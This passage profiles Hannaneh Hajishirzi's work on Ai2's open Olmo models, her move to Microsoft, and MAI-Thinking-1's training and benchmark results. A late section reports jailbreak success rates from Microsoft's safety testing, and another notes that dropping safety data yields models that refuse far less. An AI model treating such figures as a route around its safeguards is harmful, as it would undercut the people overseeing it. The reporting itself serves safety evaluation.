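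The biggest change in Olmo 3 was a "Think" version that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) reported these results for Olmo 3.1 Think, which had a longer run of reinforcement learning than the original Olmo 3. K2-V2, from the LLM360 project, was also fully open but more than twice as large.

| Test (December 2025) | OLMo 2 32B | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Qwen 3 32B | K2-V2 70B |
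|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 0.9 | 78.1 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 10.6 | 83.3 | 90.2 | 78.4 |
| Precise instructions (IFBench) | 36.4 | 68.1 | 37.3 | 57.7 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 77.1 | 86.4 | 88.8 | 88.4 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 36.4 | 57.5 | 67.3 | 64.0 |

Olmo was ahead of the open-weight Qwen 3 in competition mathematics and in following instructions, but behind it in programming and knowledge. It was trained on about a sixth as many tokens as Qwen 3. Ettinger and colleagues called Olmo the strongest fully open thinking model, which was fair for its size, though K2-V2 did better on knowledge.

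Training and evaluating the original Olmo 3 Think 32B took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that cost about $2.75 million, not counting most of the research needed to develop the training recipe.

The Olmo 3 release included the data and checkpoints from every stage, along with RL-Zero, a set of models that shows why releasing the data matters. Earlier in 2025, Hajishirzi, several other members of the Olmo team and other colleagues had found that reinforcement learning with meaningless rewards could improve some models' mathematics scores almost as much as correct rewards. One explanation is that the test questions were already in the models' training data, so almost any further training helped the models produce the answers. To guard against this, Ettinger and colleagues trained RL-Zero by reinforcement learning straight from the base model, after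 removing prompts that overlapped with the base model's training text, so that any improvement was more likely to come from the rewards.

### The OMAI project (from August 2025)

On 14 August 2025, Ai2 (2025) announced $152 million for Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI), a project to build fully open models for scientific research. The National Science Foundation contributed $75 million and Nvidia $77 million. GeekWire reported that the project would last five years. The total is about 55 times the estimated cost of Olmo 3's final training run, but it also pays for hardware, research and work at four universities.

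Smith was the principal investigator, with overall responsibility for the grant. Hajishirzi was co-principal investigator for the University of Washington, with counterparts at the universities of Hawai'i at Hilo, New Hampshire and New Mexico. Ai2's *NSF OMAI* lists Olmo 3 among the project's results, along with image and video models and coding agents. The project's own computing hardware came online in 2026.

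### Her case for full openness

Hajishirzi mainly argues that scientists cannot explain a model without knowing what data it was trained on. In Ai2's OLMo press release, she said that studying a model without its training data is like "drug discovery without clinical trials or studying the solar system without a telescope". She told Fast Company, in a remark Ai2 (2024) quoted in its newsletter, that a researcher who can only use closed models is like an astronomer "only having access to pictures of it from the newspaper".

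Public weights alone do not meet this standard. When OpenAI released open-weight models in 2025, Hajishirzi said that Ai2 was "excited to see OpenAI has joined the efforts", but GeekWire reported that she did not think the models were nearly open enough.

She also argues that openness lets more people contribute. In March 2026, about a week before news of her move to Microsoft, she spoke on a panel at Nvidia's GTC conference in San Jose with speakers including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Arthur Mensch of the French AI company Mistral. Huang said that AI needed both proprietary and open models. Briski's *The Future of AI Is Open and Proprietary*, Nvidia's account of the event, quoted Hajishirzi's concern that "progress in AI is getting limited into a few closed labs", when academics and nonprofits also want to take part. Hajishirzi added that "all this progress already has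 happened by everything being open". Published methods and data had clearly helped, and Tülu 3 relied on them, but her claim is overstated, since Tülu 3 also learned from answers written by GPT-4o, a closed model.

### The objection that weights cannot be recalled

A company can restrict or block access to a closed model if it finds people misusing it. Once a model's weights are public, anyone may have a copy, and Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) calls their release "irreversible". Critics worry that people will use such models for disinformation, scams, non-consensual intimate images or biological weapons. When OLMo came out, Axios' *Allen Institute for AI releases fully open-source large language model* (2024) noted worries that open models could be harder to regulate, and the argument that they prevent a concentration of power.

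The Tülu 3 experiments make this objection more concrete. If leaving out the safety data barely affects other skills, someone with the base model and the public recipe can train a capable version that refuses far fewer requests.

Hajishirzi appears to have said little in public about misuse, and less about regulation. In the OLMo press release she said that studying models scientifically was critical to building "safe and trustworthy AI". In an interview for IBM's *Trustworthy AI*, she mentioned that her team was working on safety features for an app that runs one of Ai2's models on a phone.

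The fullest reply with her name on it is the ethics statement in the first OLMo paper, on which she was last author. Groeneveld and colleagues accepted that people might use the models to cause harm. They argued that openness would also speed up research on preventing harm, and that a stricter licence would not remove the overall risk because comparable models were already available. The licence argument was strong for a 7B model that scored slightly below Llama 2. It would be much weaker for a model with dangerous abilities that no public model yet had, and it does not address how to undo a mistaken release.

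Ai2 has also argued that closed models are less safe than they look. When outsiders report ways around a model's safeguards, the company patches one behaviour at a time, and these "band-aids" often don't last. Open research could produce better fixes. But a company can patch a closed model for every user at once, even if the patch is temporary, whereas Ai2 cannot make people replace copies they have already downloaded.

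## The move to Microsoft (2026)

On 12 March 2026, Ai2 announced that Ali Farhadi was leaving after more than two and a half years as chief executive. Later that month, GeekWire reported that Microsoft was hiring him, Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna, who had led work on Ai2's Molmo models for images and text. All three were keeping their faculty posts at the Allen School. Sophie Lebrecht, Ai2's former chief operating officer, was also joining Microsoft.

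They were joining Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI (MAI), who had just handed over the consumer Copilot products to focus on MAI's Superintelligence team. Microsoft had formed the team in November 2025 to build large general-purpose models, partly so that it depends less on OpenAI. Suleyman calls the team's goal "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that serves people and stays under their control. In a LinkedIn post about the hires, he described Hajishirzi as "one of the most cited researchers of natural language processing in the world".

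GeekWire later counted at least ten former Ai2 staff at Microsoft, including the core of the OLMo team. The six new names were Luca Soldaini, Kyle Lo, Dirk Groeneveld, Pete Walsh, Matt Jordan and Jake Poznanski. The original OLMo paper lists Groeneveld as first author, and the OLMo 2 paper lists Walsh and Soldaini as its first two authors.

### Cost and funding

When Farhadi's departure became public, Bill Hilf, the chair of Ai2's board, mainly talked about cost. He told GeekWire it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". Ai2 could afford models the size of Olmo 3, but Hilf meant much larger ones. Farhadi wanted to work at that scale, and the board had to consider whether trying to keep up with companies that spend billions was the best use of philanthropic money.

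Ai2's funding was also changing. Paul Allen's company Vulcan had funded the institute at first, followed by his estate. By 2026 most of its support came from the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation set up under instructions Allen had left. People with knowledge of the situation told GeekWire that the fund was replacing its overall annual grant with funding for individual proposals. They expected it to favour practical uses of AI over building open foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt. Ai2's programmes for 2026 were already fully funded, so the worry was about later years. A spokesperson for the fund said Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that the fund was still developing its broader strategies.

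GeekWire concluded that the shift helped explain why researchers who build models were leaving. That is plausible for Hajishirzi, but she does not appear to have given her reasons publicly. Farhadi gave his on LinkedIn, writing that Microsoft offered a chance to do something "beyond what a frontier lab can do alone".

### Ai2 after the departures

Peter Clark, Ai2's interim chief executive, thanked those leaving and said the institute remained committed to its mission and to the OMAI project. An Ai2 spokesperson later told GeekWire that there had been "a small number of departures" and that "Ai2's mission remains unchanged". Those who left included several of the people who knew most about building OLMo.

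OMAI continued under Noah Smith, who stayed at Ai2, and its new computing cluster came online that spring. Hajishirzi had been the project's co-principal investigator for the University of Washington. She kept her university post after leaving Ai2, but it is unclear whether she still holds the OMAI role.

In a question-and-answer post on 4 May, Clark said that Ai2 would work on longer-term research, open models, and applications in scientific discovery, robotics and environmental science. The plan kept open models but also included the applied work that the main funder reportedly preferred.

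### Her post at Microsoft

Hajishirzi's X profile lists her as a vice president at Microsoft AI. A Microsoft spokesperson told GeekWire that the former Ai2 staff were working on the Superintelligence team's "core mission and AI model post-training". The post-training work fits her experience with Tülu, but the spokesperson was describing the whole group and did not specify her duties.

The team's first reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, came out soon after she arrived. Suleyman (2026) announced it on 2 June in *Building a hill-climbing machine*, as one of seven models that Microsoft had developed itself. Its technical report, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, gives "The Microsoft AI Team" as its author and lists no individual contributors, so it is impossible to tell what Hajishirzi did on the model, if anything. The release came about ten weeks after the news of her move, so much of the work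 must have been done before she joined. But some of the training data dates from March 2026, so the last stages of training probably overlapped with the Ai2 group's arrival. The report also cites *Olmix*, her February 2026 paper with Jordan, Soldaini, Lo and others on choosing mixtures of training data. Microsoft's team therefore knew her research, but the citation is not evidence that she worked on the model.

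### Training without distillation

Microsoft built MAI-Thinking-1 without distillation from other companies' models. Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In the simplest version, the student learns to predict the teacher's answers to a large number of requests. The student can also learn to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next word, which contain more information than the answer alone. Distillation is popular because copying good reasoning takes much less computation than discovering it by trial and error.

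Hajishirzi's earlier projects had used it, for example when Tülu 3 trained on answers from GPT-4o.

Microsoft AI accepted that distillation is faster but argued that a model's abilities should be "learned, not inherited". It gave two main reasons. First, a distilled model is tied to its teacher's design and adapts badly to new situations, which would limit how far later training can improve it. Second, *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026) argues that developers cannot fully understand a model, or credibly improve it, unless they can account for what shaped it. Avoiding rivals' models also suits Microsoft, which wants to depend less on OpenAI.

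MAI-Thinking-1's results show that a developer with enough computing power can build a strong reasoning model this way. Testing whether distillation would have made the model worse would require training a distilled version for comparison.

### How Microsoft trained the model

MAI-Thinking-1 has about 1 trillion weights, which let it store a great deal of knowledge, but its "mixture of experts" design uses only about 35 billion of them for each token. Half of its 78 layers each contain 512 small networks, called experts, and for each token a router picks the 8 that seem most useful.

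Pre-training used 30 trillion tokens of web pages, public code, books, papers and news, and mid-training added 3.55 trillion. Counting only the weights in use for each token, this took about 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, more than five times the figure for OLMo 2 32B. Unlike Ai2 with OLMo 2, Microsoft used no machine-written text in pre-training, and it tried to filter such text out of the pages it collected. It still made minor use of other companies' models to prepare the data. For example, an Alibaba model helped find near-duplicate documents so that Microsoft could remove the extra copies.

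Next came reinforcement learning, which started from a model that had never trained on worked-out chains of reasoning. Microsoft adapted a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, each answer gets a reward *R*, and the method compares each reward with the rest of the group:

advantage of an answer = (*R* − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

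Suppose the model writes four answers, and only one is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43 = 1.73, and the others get −0.58 each. Training then makes the correct answer more likely and the others less likely. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, their rewards are the same and the model learns nothing from them. Microsoft therefore used groups of 128 answers and kept only problems that the model solved between 10% and 80% of the time.

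For mathematics, the reward came from comparing the final answer with the known one, as in Tülu 3. For most of the training, Microsoft also subtracted a penalty for length:

penalty = 0.25 × share of answers that are correct × (length of answer / maximum length)

An answer half the maximum length loses 0.075 on a problem the model solves 60% of the time and 0.025 on one it solves 20% of the time. The penalty discourages rambling on easy problems while leaving room for long reasoning on hard ones.

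The team trained three specialist models separately, which let different groups work in parallel:

- One learned science, mathematics and competitive programming.
- One learned to work on software over many steps, using tools.
- One learned to be helpful and safe.

Microsoft then collected good answers from all three models and trained a single model to predict them. This is also distillation, but from Microsoft's own models. A short final round of reinforcement learning improved the combined model's safety and style and reduced unnecessary refusals.

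### Results

The report's main scores are listed below. Sonnet and Opus are Anthropic's models, and Kimi K2.6 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The other developers' scores come from their own publications, so the testing conditions may differ.

| Test (June 2026) | MAI-Thinking-1 | Kimi K2.6 | GPT-5.4 | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 97.0 | – | – | 99.8 | 95.6 |
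| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 84.2 | 90.5 | 92.8 | 91.3 | 89.9 |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 73.5 | 80.2 | – | 80.8 | 79.6 |
| Harder software tasks (SWE-Bench Pro) | 52.8 | 58.6 | 57.7 | 53.4 | – |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 46.0 | 66.7 | 75.1 | 65.4 | 59.1 |

Microsoft AI acknowledged that MAI-Thinking-1 "does not lead the field". The model was excellent at mathematics but clearly behind on command-line tasks, which it had not been specifically trained for. Kimi K2.6 outscored it on all seven science, mathematics and coding tests for which the report gives both models' results. MAI-Thinking-1 scored much higher than Olmo 3.1 Think 32B on AIME 2025 (97.0 to 78.1) but only slightly higher on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions (69 to 68.1).

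Microsoft's announcement also emphasised that people preferred MAI-Thinking-1 to Sonnet 4.6. Professional raters compared the two on 1,276 tasks without knowing which was which. They preferred MAI-Thinking-1 on 49% and Sonnet on 45%, and called the rest ties. The advantage came from shorter answers and better style, while the two were about equal in accuracy and following instructions. Against Opus 4.6, MAI-Thinking-1 won 43% of comparisons and lost 52%.

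Microsoft tested the model's safety with about 9,500 jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around its refusals. Simple ones worked 4.4% of the time, combinations of techniques 17.6%, and attacks that adapted to the model's replies 26.8%. These rates were similar to those of Sonnet and Opus, which were tested with their developers' additional safety filters. The results don't measure how much harm a successful jailbreak could cause. Microsoft did not run structured tests of whether the model could help someone do something dangerous, such as build a weapon, and its in-house red team did not test the model's use of tools.

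### What Microsoft and Ai2 release

Microsoft published much more about MAI-Thinking-1 than a fully closed lab would, but much less than Ai2 publishes about OLMo.

| | MAI-Thinking-1 | An OLMo release |
|---|---|---|
| Technical report | Public, over 100 pages | Public |
| Weights | Not offered for download; customers use the model through Microsoft's Foundry service | Public |
| Training data | Types of source and filtering methods described; full list of datasets withheld | Public |
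| Training code | Methods and many settings described | Public |
| Checkpoints | Some results from during training | Hundreds or thousands of copies of the weights |
| Evaluation | Public test results and methods; many in-house tests private | Tools public |

The report is useful to other developers because it gives the sizes of the test models, the learning rates, the reward formulas and several problems that the team ran into. For example, MAI-Thinking-1 scored 60% on a test of finding repeated items in long texts, while the best models scored 95%. Training a much smaller Microsoft model on 1,000 examples of the same kind of task raised its score above 90%. The team had no evidence that this training made models better at anything else, so it stopped prioritising the test.

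Microsoft also calls its data "clean" and "traceable", but only Microsoft can trace it, because the company withholds the full list of datasets for privacy, legal, safety and competitive reasons. To keep test questions out of the training data, it excluded everything from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and datasets, and removed passages that closely matched known tests. Microsoft AI admitted that these methods are "imperfect". Unlike with OLMo, outside researchers cannot check the training text, so they have to trust Microsoft's filtering.

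Microsoft avoids distillation on the grounds that developers need to know what shaped a model. Hajishirzi made a similar argument for open data, but she wanted outside scientists to have that knowledge too. However, keeping the weights lets Microsoft withdraw the model later, which Ai2 cannot do with OLMo.

MAI-Thinking-1 entered public preview on Foundry on 12 August. Later that month, *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) described Farhadi as the leader of the Superintelligence team and "self-sufficiency" as its long-term mission.

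### MAI-Base-2

On 15 October, Microsoft AI (2026) published a post on the pre-training work behind a larger model, MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 80 billion for each token. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*, pre-training took 38 days on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. That is about 14.6 million chip-hours, more than ten times as many as Ai2 used to train and evaluate Olmo 3 Think 32B, and on newer, faster chips. This scale makes Hilf's doubts about whether a nonprofit could keep up understandable.

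Suleyman told staff the same day that MAI-Base-2 was better than the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had needed a quarter of the computing power. In *微软AI负责人* (2026), the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) relayed his remarks from Business Insider. The comparison relied on private information about OpenAI's models, so outsiders could not check it.

Suleyman made a more modest comparison in November, after OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs report how well their models predict text. OpenAI used log-perplexity, where lower scores are better. GPT-4 had scored about 0.91 and OpenAI's newest models below 0.8. Faisal (2026) reported in *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* that MAI-Base-2 scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test, which Suleyman said put it "in the same ballpark" as GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

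MAI-Base-2 is a base model, so it still needs post-training. Microsoft said it was using the Ai2 group for that work. On 17 November, Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) introduced another set of models, including MAI Code 2 for programming. The reasoning model on the company's site was still MAI-Thinking-1.
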